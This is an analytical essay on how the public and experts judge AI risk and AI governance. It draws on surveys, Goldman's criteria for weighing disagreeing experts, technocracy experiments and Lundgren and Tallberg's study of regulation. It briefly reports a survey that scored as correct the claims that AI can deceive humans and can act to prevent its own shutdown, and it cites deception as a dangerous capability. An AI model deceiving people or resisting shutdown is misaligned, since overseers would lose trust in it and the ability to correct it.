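
People who worked in technology, used AI often, or rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were much like the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to company involvement. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who rated their knowledge as advanced or expert, 52% among those who worked in AI or machine learning, and 39% among low scorers.

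One explanation is that many of the self-rated experts overestimated themselves. When Bryson Gillette asked how superhuman AI would develop, 36% of the self-rated experts expected something to prevent it, compared with 31% of low scorers and 15% of high scorers. But people who work on AI presumably know something about it, and they have other reasons to favour companies. They may have seen careful colleagues at work, or they may want to keep their jobs.

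The high and low scorers differ in more than knowledge, so comparing them doesn't show that teaching people about AI would turn them against the companies. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college. The low scorers were younger and more often Republican, and 78% had no college education. Any of these differences could affect whom people trust. Worry may also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI probably read more about it.

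The test is another problem. Respondents had to say whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and "yes" counted as correct. Fewer than half got either right. Anyone who believes both things is likely to be wary of AI developers, so a high score partly measures wariness. The low-scoring group had only about 300 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, and some of them may have clicked through the questions without reading. To measure the effect of knowledge, a researcher would have to inform a randomly chosen half of the respondents and compare them with the rest.

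### Where experts and the public differ

Comparing the public with real experts hints at what people might think if they knew far more, though this comparison has the same weakness. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States.

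| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

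The typical expert is much more optimistic than the public about what AI will do, but hardly any more willing to leave it to companies. The two groups hold similar views on who can be relied on to handle AI. Among experts, 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, and about six in ten of the public agreed.

These experts are not a random sample of the field, so Pew's results describe only those who answered. They also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. People drawn to a career in AI probably liked the technology to begin with, and they are well placed to gain from it. Their optimism about their own prospects may be correct but not apply to people in other jobs, such as cashiers.

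### Choosing between experts who disagree

Philosophers have asked how a layperson ought to choose when experts contradict each other. The best-known answer is from Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, who lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- the experts' credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

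Anderson proposes similar criteria for anyone with a high school education and access to the web. They would first ask whether a scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest, and answers criticism from other researchers, and then check whether the scientists who pass these tests agree.

Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to look up. Anderson ranks people from laypersons through science graduates and active researchers to the leaders of a field, and gives much more weight to those at the top. This works well on climate change because agreement rises with expertise, reaching 97% among climatologists who publish on the subject. It helps little on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*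 (2025). But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers' estimates of extinction risk range from effectively zero to near certainty.

It is also unclear which credentials count. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing whether rival governments will rush to deploy it. In a 2026 survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens would. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the split reflects incompatible views of how the technology will develop. If so, the foreign policy experts are relying on technical experts who disagree.

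Arguments are harder to use, because a novice usually can't check the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. But he warns that a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are. Anderson's test is only whether a reply has the right form. If a creationist says there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of early whales, and then repeats that there are none, a person with no training in biology can tell that the creationist hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

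This test only works if both sides argue in public. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic published its reasons, while the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic did better by Goldman's standard, but officials who can't disclose classified evidence would look just as bad if they were right. Anderson counts it against scientists if they refuse to share data or methods "for no good reason", but AI companies can say that publishing a dangerous model's details would itself be dangerous. That is sometimes true, but outsiders have trouble telling when it is just a convenient excuse.

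### Counting experts

When arguments don't settle a question, a layperson can ask what most experts think. Goldman uses probability theory to show why the number of experts who agree can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert would call a model dangerous 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the model is dangerous.

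What a second warning adds depends on how the second expert reached it:

- If he ran his own tests and is equally reliable, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.
- If he repeats whatever she says, he would have agreed whether or not she was right. The odds multiply by one and stay at 80%.
- If he checks her work and would agree 90% of the time when she is right but 60% of the time when she is wrong, the odds multiply by 1.5, to 6 to 1, or 86%.

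A hundred followers therefore add nothing to their leader's opinion, and a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of dependent ones. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that followers never add anything. He may be right, since a follower who is good at picking whom to follow gives us some evidence about the leader by choosing him.

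Laypeople can use surveys to learn what AI researchers think, but the impression they get depends on which average they see. A 2023 survey asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53% would give the same two figures. An advocate of tighter rules can accurately quote the mean, and a sceptic the median. Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% before it began.

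In another question from 2023, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which argues for international controls, describes a "broad consensus" in the field that the threat is significant. That is fair if it means that many researchers think the risk is too large to ignore, but there is no consensus on its size. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but it is less useful for making decisions, because a government that waits for agreement has in effect decided to let development continue.

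In a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to bring experts closer to agreement. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Dangerous capabilities, such as an aptitude for deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards in place.

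"Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (even from a computer failure), or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside the 5% median of 2023. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how far individual experts disagreed.

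Experts in a Delphi study see one another's answers, so their final opinions aren't independent. Goldman would not dismiss them for that, because an expert who weighs a colleague's reasons before agreeing does add evidence. The concern is how many experts moved towards the group without weighing the reasons. Anonymity should reduce the pressure to conform, but it can't help if most of the panel had read the same few authors beforehand.

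The panel held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing the risks, and judged AI users and the public most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility partly by who can reduce a risk and whose failure would let the harm happen, the sense in which a factory owner is responsible for a chemical leak. Holding developers responsible in this sense does not mean the panel favored company control.

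### Employers and track records

Laypeople can often find out whether an expert has a conflict of interest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He adds that a conflict of interest can bias the judgement of even sincere people.

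AI experts show a similar, smaller difference. In the Pew survey, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had about the same confidence in the government. Working for a company may make people think better of companies. People who already thought well of companies may also have been more willing to work for one, and employees may know of precautions that outsiders never see. Pew's category covered any private business, so the figures don't isolate the few companies that build frontier models. Still, nearly two in five experts at private companies had doubts about companies, and those doubts are harder to attribute to self-interest.

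The same reasoning might make a warning from a company's leader especially credible, since it seems to go against the leader's interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. But such a warning can also help the company by making its product sound powerful or by presenting the company as the responsible developer in a dangerous race. The people who contradict him have interests too, since alarm helps campaigners raise money and academics compete for grants. A layperson who discounted everyone with a stake in the answer would have few people left to listen to.

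Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence, and he explains how a novice can judge one. Nobody without training can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Novices can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year in the same way, but not forecasts of extinction. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

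The Delphi panel's estimates fall in between. They run to late 2030, and there are enough of them for a rough test. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and another six at 5% or more give an expected total of at least 2.1 catastrophes (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05) if nothing is done beyond current practice. A single disaster could count under several headings, so a total of zero would be less surprising than that figure suggests, and people may disagree about whether a loss of democratic norms is civilisational in scale. Still, a layperson in 2031 will be better able to judge these 272 experts than anyone is now, though by then companies and governments will have made many of the decisions on which she wanted their advice.

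## From trusting scientists to letting them decide

A person who trusts an expert may still want the expert to advise rather than decide. In surveys that measure trust and deference separately, the two are associated with different views of the public's role.

### Measuring the wish to let scientists decide

Researchers usually measure deference to scientific authority with two statements from a longer list Dominique Brossard drew up in 2002. One is "Scientists know best what is good for the public". The other is that scientists should act on their own judgement, even if they have to persuade others that it is right. In *Deference and decision-making in science and society*, Howell, Wirz and colleagues (2020) used national American data and found that deference predicted anti-democratic views about who should make decisions on science. People who trusted scientists, or who saw science as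 authoritative knowledge, tended to be more deferential, yet both attitudes predicted pro-democratic views.

Howell (2019), in *Science & the Authoritarian*, her doctoral thesis, gives detailed figures for one technology, human gene editing. They come from a YouGov survey of 1,600 adults in December 2016 and January 2017, which measured three attitudes:

- deference, with the two statements above
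- belief in the authority of science, with statements such as "Science is the best way to understand the world"
- trust in university scientists, industry scientists and medical professionals as sources of information on scientific controversies

Respondents then said whether the scientific community could guide new technologies responsibly, whether scientists should consult the public before using gene editing on humans, and whether citizens should have a say in any new regulations. Each figure below shows the link with one attitude, holding constant the other two, age, religion, politics and several other factors.

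| Attitude | Scientists can guide technology responsibly (coefficient) | Scientists should consult the public (coefficient) | Citizens should have a say in regulation (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| Belief in the authority of science | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.05 (not significant) | 1.11 (not significant) |

All three attitudes go with confidence in scientists, but only deference goes with wanting the public less involved.

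The coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. A person one standard deviation above average on deference (about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale) scored about 0.4 points lower (0.25 × 1.51) on agreement that scientists should consult the public. The average answer was 5.2 out of 7, so this person would still score about 4.8, in favor of consultation.

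On regulation, 55% of the sample wanted citizens to have a say. Suppose a person with the average deference score of 3.7 has a 55% chance of wanting this. With an odds ratio of 0.78 per point, the chance would be about 65% for an otherwise similar person who scored 2. For one who scored 6, it would be considerably lower but still about 41%.

Howell describes this kind of deference as authoritarian, which seems too strong for the answers people gave. Someone who says citizens should have no say in gene-editing rules may want Congress to write them. Howell also concedes that the deference statements have validity and reliability problems. For example, it isn't clear whether a person who agrees that scientists know best is accepting their opinion or letting them decide.

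Belief in science had almost no correlation with wanting consultation (0.05) before Howell controlled for the other attitudes. Many people who believe strongly in science are also deferent, and deference is linked to wanting less consultation, which nearly cancels out the positive link with belief in science. That positive link appears only when comparing people who are equally deferent. Some of it may come from respondents who agree with almost any statement, since they would endorse both science and consultation. This habit can't explain the negative link with deference, because it would make deferent people look keener on consultation than they are.

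In the thesis, trust in scientists had no significant link with answers to either democratic question, whereas Howell and colleagues reported a positive link a year later. Neither study found that people who trusted scientists more wanted the public less involved.

Deferent people also liked gene editing more, especially for enhancing human abilities, which may be another reason they cared less about consultation. Howell did not control for these attitudes when she predicted views on public involvement. People who want the technology have a reason to leave the decision to scientists, who will probably allow it, and to exclude the public, who might not.

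People who answered more factual questions about genetics correctly were more likely to want public consultation, while people who felt well informed were less likely to. The second group resembles the self-rated AI experts in the Future of Life Institute's survey, who were more open than others to company involvement.

### Designing a policy, deciding on it and carrying it out

Political scientists use "technocracy" to mean rule by unelected experts, or a larger role for them in government. People who favour a larger role could want experts to do any of several jobs. Eri Bertsou distinguished between these jobs in a 2017 conjoint experiment with 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. Each person chose once between two procedures for making policy on one of five issues: climate change, same-sex partnerships, immigration, security, or taxes and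 pensions. *The Lure of Technocrats* (Panel, Paulis and colleagues, 2023) later built on this experiment.

The procedures varied in who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who carried it out. Each stage could be assigned to a committee of independent experts, EU bodies or national politicians. The final decision could also be made by referendum, giving 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 possible procedures.

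Respondents chose a procedure 9 percentage points more often when experts designed the policy than when the national government did. They also chose it 9 points more often when experts carried the policy out than when a cross-party committee of parliament did. For the final decision, they chose a procedure no more or less often when experts decided than when parliament voted, but about 5 points more often when there was a referendum than when parliament voted.

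On average, respondents were as willing to let an unelected committee of experts decide as to let their elected parliament decide. Poland was the only country where they clearly preferred parliament, by 8 points.

On climate change, experts gained 18 points for designing the policy, 18 for carrying it out and 7.5 for making the decision. On the other four issues, they gained between 5 and 10 points for designing the policy and showed no significant gain for making the decision.

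### The appeal of expert ministers

Panel and colleagues asked about people instead of procedures. In July 2021 they showed about 9,700 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom pairs of imaginary candidates for prime minister or for minister of finance, education, agriculture or foreign affairs. The candidates differed in career, experience in the field, party membership, policy goals, and whether they would follow the parliamentary majority, public opinion or their own expertise.

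Panel and colleagues found that experience in the field raised a candidate's chances by about 4 points. An earlier Spanish experiment, which they discuss, found an effect of 30 points for finance ministers, but it described one candidate as "a renowned expert in economics" and the other as having no professional experience in the subject. Panel and colleagues instead compared, for example, a professor of agronomy with a professor of public law. The word "expert" is flattering, and few people would choose a candidate described as having no experience. Polls that ask about "experts" in general probably exaggerate support for them in the same way.

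Respondents preferred expert ministers to much the same degree in each ministry, and the results for prime minister were similar. Foreign affairs was a partial exception, since experience in the field made no significant difference in four of the six countries. Panel and colleagues contrast this stability with Bertsou's results, in which support for experts depended on the issue.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Apart from climate change, Bertsou's results were also fairly stable across issues, with only small differences between the other four. The main question is why climate stood out. Bertsou's respondents didn't know which policy the experts would produce, but on climate they could easily guess that scientists would want to cut emissions, and those who agreed had a reason to put scientists in charge. Panel and colleagues stated each candidate's policy goals, so their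 respondents had less to guess. They also didn't ask about a moral issue like same-sex partnerships, so they were less likely to find one on which people wanted experts to stay out.

The experts also had different powers. Ministers normally answer to a parliament that can reject their laws, while Bertsou's committee could take parliament's place, so people might accept expert ministers but hesitate over the committee. But candidates who promised to follow the parliamentary majority generally lost support compared with those who would rely on their own expertise, by more than 15 points for prime minister in Italy and Poland. Many respondents there apparently did not value parliament's control over a minister.

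In France, Germany and the UK, however, ministerial candidates gained support by promising to follow citizens' wishes. The most popular combination Panel and colleagues report was a 40-year-old woman from a working-class family, an academic with experience in the field and no party affiliation, who would do what citizens preferred. She had a 66.5% chance of beating her rival. Respondents seem to have wanted her knowledge without giving up their influence over how she used it.

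### When an expert proposes something people dislike

An expert can also make people more willing to accept a policy. Vittori, Paulis and colleagues (2023), in *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, tested this with 5,003 Italians in the summer of 2021. At the time, Mario Draghi, a former central banker, led a government of party politicians and independent experts. Respondents rated five proposals from 0 to 10, including a higher wealth tax and tighter entry rules for asylum seekers. The researchers randomly attributed each proposal to either a real expert minister or the leader of a party in the coalition.

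Proposals from expert ministers scored half a point higher on average. The gain came mostly from people whose politics would have led them to oppose the proposal. For right-wing proposals, the estimated effect of an expert minister was

1.73 − 0.23 × position on the left–right scale

where low numbers mean left. A left-wing respondent at 2 therefore gave the proposal about 1.3 points more when it came from an expert minister, while a right-wing respondent at 8 gave it about the same score either way. For left-wing proposals the pattern was reversed, with a gain of about 0.75 at position 8 and none at position 2.

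This may mean that people accept an unwelcome policy more readily when they think an expert has good reasons for it. But the study compared the expert only with the leader of a party on the side that the proposal came from. A left-wing Italian who read about tighter asylum rules saw either an independent minister or the leader of a right-wing party, whom she probably disliked. Much of the expert's advantage may have come from not being that leader. An expert minister from a right-wing party would have been a useful third option.

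### Who has the last word

The Italian ministers only proposed laws, but Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, studied how acceptable people find it when experts have the final say. In August 2021 they asked 5,008 Italians to imagine that the country had introduced an inheritance tax or legalised soft drugs. For each issue, respondents read about one of 12 decision procedures and rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. In each procedure, parliament, a government of experts or voters in a referendum made the decision, either alone or after consulting one or both of the others.

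People found a referendum the most acceptable way to decide on the inheritance tax. A government of experts deciding alone was no more acceptable than parliament deciding alone, and people who favoured the tax seemed to like it even less. Consulting experts before parliament decided made the process more acceptable, most clearly to people who opposed the tax, but consulting citizens first made no difference.

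One survey found that an expert minister made proposals more popular, while another, conducted in the same country within a few weeks, found that an expert government made decisions no more acceptable. The obvious difference is that parliament still had to approve the minister's proposals. The surveys also differed in other ways, since respondents judged policies from real, named ministers in the first and the decision procedures of imaginary governments in the second. But the pattern fits Bertsou's finding that people prefer experts designing policies to experts making the decisions.

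Whether people liked the policy generally mattered more than who had decided on it. Supporters of the tax or the legalisation rated almost every procedure higher than opponents did. The experiment can't show whether people would side with experts whom parliament had overruled, because everyone consulted always agreed with the decision.

A Finnish experiment in early 2025 measured separately whether people believed a report and whether they wanted the government to act on it. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated a report about 8 points more likely to be true when it came from university researchers than from the government, but they rated changing government policy in response only 3 points more desirable. They rated a think tank's report about as likely to be true as the government's, but changing policy in response 7.5 points less desirable. Some respondents evidently believed the report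 without wanting its source to steer policy.

### Stealth democracy and distrust of politicians

In their 2002 book *Stealth Democracy*, John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse gave an influential explanation of why people might want to give power to experts rather than demand more for themselves. They argued that many Americans have little wish to take part in politics, or even to watch it. These people would like competent decision-makers with nothing to gain personally to run the government in the background, and want to be able to step in only if something goes badly wrong. In this view, people who favour experts are mainly trying to avoid the arguing and bargaining of ordinary politics.

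Researchers measure this attitude partly by asking whether business leaders or independent experts should make political decisions. A common version of the question is whether a country would work better if it left decisions to "experts instead of politicians or citizens". A person might agree because she admires experts, despises politicians, or doesn't want to spend her time studying policy.

The rival explanation is that people who ask for experts are expressing distrust of politicians. Panel and colleagues cite several surveys in which people unhappy with parties, or with democracy in their country, were more likely to support rule by experts. In Bertsou's experiment, the experts also gained support among people with low or medium trust in politics. If distrust is the main cause, the demand for experts should fall when politicians do better, and people should turn against experts who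 start to look like politicians.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Bertsou's respondents preferred referendums to parliamentary votes, and the Italians in the inheritance-tax experiment liked referendums best, which is not what we would expect from people who want to be left alone. Panel and colleagues found that business leaders had no consistent advantage over members of parliament, even though business leaders are part of the stealth democracy measure and people who only want to be rid of politicians should welcome any outsider. Academics did have an advantage in Italy, Poland and Spain, even over candidates with the same experience and independence from parties.

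Vittori and colleagues also found that the benefit of an expert minister was no larger among Italians who distrusted political institutions. That counts against the distrust explanation. But Draghi's coalition included the two parties that had attracted most of the distrustful voters, so those voters had less reason than usual to object to a party leader's proposal.

Distrust can also extend to experts. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?* (2026), which draws on more than 7,500 respondents in five countries, reports that people with more populist views are less willing to accept expert advice. Populists see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite, and they can easily see professors as part of that elite. Distrust of politicians may therefore lead some people to want experts to decide and others to want a referendum.

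*Socio-economic status and authority deference* (Losi, 2025) proposes that deference helps explain why less privileged Europeans engage less with science. They may stay out of public debate because they think decisions about science belong to experts, not because they are indifferent. If so, inviting them to a meeting will not by itself make them feel entitled to speak.

### Who should have a say on gene editing

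Human gene editing shows how these attitudes combine when a new technology raises both technical and moral questions. Scientists can change one patient's DNA, for example to treat sickle cell disease. They could also edit the germline, making changes that a person's descendants would inherit. Scientists can test how often an edit hits the wrong gene, but experiments can't settle whether parents should be able to choose a child's traits.

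Renner, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*, surveyed 2,517 American adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. They asked how important it was to involve each of 12 groups in the technology's future development and use:

| Group | Very or extremely important | Not at all or mostly not important |
|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 61% | 9% |
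| Industry scientists | 54% | 13% |
| Citizens | 50% | 17% |
| Professional bioethics commissions | 48% | 16% |
| Government bioethics commission | 46% | 20% |
| Government agencies | 36% | 26% |
| Courts | 35% | 31% |
| Non-profit organisations | 29% | 36% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 28% | 34% |
| Religious organisations | 24% | 52% |
| Elected officials | 20% | 49% |
| Large technology companies | 19% | 55% |

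Scientists came first, but half of respondents also rated citizens' involvement very or extremely important, and another third rated it somewhat important. Many must therefore have wanted both groups involved.

Elected officials came second to last, though they are the main way citizens influence the law in a democracy. Respondents may have wanted more direct influence, or they may just have been thinking of the politicians they knew. The low rating fits the distrust explanation better than the explanation that people are content to let others run things.

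Being involved is also different from having the last word, so the survey doesn't show whose view people think should win.

Renner and colleagues also asked whether future public debate about gene-editing policy should focus more on science or on the public's values. About half of respondents (51%) wanted more focus on science, 25% wanted more on values and 24% wanted an equal split. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to favour science (63% versus 38%).

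This preference for science fits poorly with people's moral objections to gene editing. Nearly half of respondents (48%) agreed that humanity should not have the power to edit the germline, and about 60% thought gene editing would cross boundaries that people should never cross. Experiments cannot show where such boundaries lie. Perhaps some respondents took "science" to mean a calm discussion of the facts, without slogans or party politics, and did not mean that scientists should settle the moral question.

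The researchers also divided people by a broader attitude, which they call the cultural authority of science. Among those who scored high on it, 69% wanted debate to focus on science, compared with 28% of those who scored low. But this measure combines trust in science, deference to scientists and confidence in technology. Howell's results suggest that some of these can be linked to more support for public involvement and others to less, so the combined score can't show which of them makes people want to set values aside.

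### From gene editing to AI

None of these experiments was about AI, but the difference between trusting experts and letting them decide probably applies to AI too, since it appears in several countries and on subjects as different as gene editing and inheritance tax. If so, higher ratings for AI scientists would not show that the public wanted them to choose how much risk to accept, and the low ratings in the survey by Walter and colleagues don't show that people want AI scientists kept out of the discussion.

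The preference for experts as advisers may also carry over to AI. Italians approved of parliament consulting experts before it decided, which is similar to what the House of Commons committee wants for AI safety thresholds in Britain. But the Italian experts always agreed with parliament and with each other. AI experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows whether consulting them would make a decision more acceptable if half of them advised against it.

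The effects are unlikely to be the same size for frontier AI. Bertsou's respondents read about a committee of independent experts, and Panel and colleagues offered professors at public universities. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. For gene editing, Americans rated industry scientists far above large technology companies, but the survey gave Google and Microsoft as examples of such companies, and respondents may have seen little connection between either one and gene editing. With AI, the industry scientists work for the technology companies, and it is unclear which of the two ratings would apply.

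Leaving a decision to scientists also has different consequences for the two technologies. An American company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a gene therapy, so a regulator can still stop the scientists developing one even if the public defers to them. An AI developer needs no such approval to release a model. Someone who pictured medical-style supervision when agreeing that AI scientists know best could be leaving the decision to the companies that employ those scientists.

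## Government rules, company self-regulation and outside checks

People who don't want to leave AI safety to the companies can ask the government to write the rules, or let the companies write them and have an outsider check their work. A large experiment compared government rules with self-regulation, in which an industry's companies write and enforce their own rules. The evidence on outside checks comes from simpler polls, which find overwhelming support for such checks.

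### Safety matters more than who writes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI that had three features:

- purpose: to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen innovation in AI
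- author: government authorities, or technology firms
- level: national, or international

The 14,239 respondents considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. For each domain, they read a short text about the hopes and worries, which for policing included better security and violations of privacy. They then saw three pairs of proposals, picked one from each pair, and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each respondent judged 18 proposals, for a total of 256,302.

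Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points. Who made the rules, and whether they were international or national, mattered much less. Respondents chose proposals with government rules 51.4% of the time and those with company rules 48.6%, a gap of 2.8 points. The gap between international and national rules was also about 3 points.

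These averages include many pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice revealed nothing about how people weigh safety against innovation. The computer never paired a proposal with an exact copy, so each of the eight possible proposals could face seven others, three of which shared its purpose. In such pairs, a proposal wins half the time on average. When safety and innovation did meet, safety therefore won

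(56.3% − 3/7 × 50%) ÷ 4/7 ≈ 61%

of the time. The same calculation for authorship gives between 52% and 53%, so government rules only just beat company rules when people had to pick one or the other.

The ratings also show little hostility to self-regulation. The researchers estimate that the least popular combination (national rules that companies write to promote innovation) scored about 4.5 out of 7, above the midpoint of 4 and only about a third of a point below the most popular combination.

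### Where people want the government to write the rules

The average preference for government is small, but it varies widely between countries. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A negative figure means people preferred the second option.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
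|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government rules. Brazilians slightly preferred company rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. South Africa's estimate is larger than Brazil's but much less certain. Few South Africans with little education took part, so the researchers compensated by counting some respondents up to 16 times. The result therefore depends heavily on a handful of people. India's sample had the same problem, and without this weighting, Indians' preference for government rules became statistically significant.

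The preference for government rules also varied by domain. It was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 points in warfare, but only 0.6 points in the workplace, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily in the workplace because companies are the main users of AI there. Police forces and armies already belong to the state, so someone who wants government rules for police facial recognition may only mean that the government should run the police.

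This matters for frontier AI, which the experiment did not ask about. Companies build and sell frontier models, so the decision to release one looks more like a workplace question than a policing one. But the same model can be used by offices, police forces and armies, and it is hard to say which use people would have in mind if a pollster asked who should write the rules for it.

Trust only partly explains the preference for government rules. Respondents who trusted their government preferred those rules more strongly. Yet people in most of the countries had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, and even those who trusted the companies slightly preferred government rules. Confidence in the two was also correlated (0.44), so many people must have trusted both or neither and were not choosing between one they trusted and one they didn't.

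The preference for government was stronger among people who knew more about AI. It was also 8.6 points larger among people with a high income, a university education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. People with none of these made up almost half of the sample and cared more about safety than those with all three. Politicians and officials who discuss AI mostly with other professionals could easily overestimate how much everyone else objects to companies writing the rules.

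The preference also grew during the survey. It was about 4 points stronger in the second domain that respondents considered than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. Since the overall average was 2.9 points, the preference in the first domain must have been only about half a point:

2.9 − (0 + 4.0 + 2.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6

The domains appeared in random order, so the subject of the first one can't be the reason. Perhaps people looked at the purpose of the rules first and only noticed who was writing them after several rounds. Their preference for safety hardly changed.

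The true preferences may also be somewhat stronger than measured. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". People who click at random pull every result towards 50%, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

### Do current policies go against public opinion?

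Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the main approaches to regulating AI are in "systematic misalignment" with what citizens want. They describe the American approach as national self-regulation that favours innovation, the combination respondents liked least. They consider the EU's approach the closest to public preferences. They argue that rules that conflict with public opinion may provoke resistance and weaken confidence in regulators.

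The claim is convincing about safety. Safety led innovation by 16.8 points in the United States and by more than 20 points in Germany and the UK, so a government that openly put innovation first would be going against a clear preference in all three countries.

The claim is much weaker for self-regulation. The most and least popular combinations in the United States differed by 20 points (16.8 + 2.8 + 0.4), and the purpose of the rules accounts for 84% of that difference. The researchers estimate that Americans would choose national safety rules written by companies about 57% of the time, and national innovation rules written by the government about 43%. An American company that convinced people its rules put safety first would therefore be closer to public opinion than a government that wrote rules to speed up development.

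A marginal mean close to 50% can also occur either because hardly anyone cares who writes the rules, or because nearly half the population firmly wants the government to write them and nearly half firmly wants the companies to. If the population is divided in this way, the question could become a bitter political fight.

In China, the public preference for government rules matches existing policy, while in Brazil, moving away from self-regulation would go slightly against public opinion. American policy has changed since December 2025. The June 2026 order and the export controls that followed gave the government a much larger role in model releases than the researchers' description suggests, although testing is still formally voluntary.

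Respondents may also have chosen "people's safety" because few people would say they are against it. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing benefits as well as risks, but respondents didn't have to give up any particular product or cure to get more safety. They also didn't have to believe that the rules would work. Those who doubted that companies would keep their own safety promises could only express that by choosing the government.

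### Relying on a checker instead of the company

The experiment did not include outside checks, meaning testing, auditing or standard-setting by a body the developer does not control. Such checks could change people's views of company rules, because they let people accept a company's work without trusting the company.

A home buyer is in a similar position. She doesn't need to trust what the seller says about the roof if she can send a surveyor to inspect it. The seller would probably call the roof sound whatever its condition, so his opinion is of little use to her. The surveyor's report is useful because it would have been different if the roof had leaked. She does have to trust the surveyor, which would be foolish if the seller had paid him, kept him out of the attic or edited the report.

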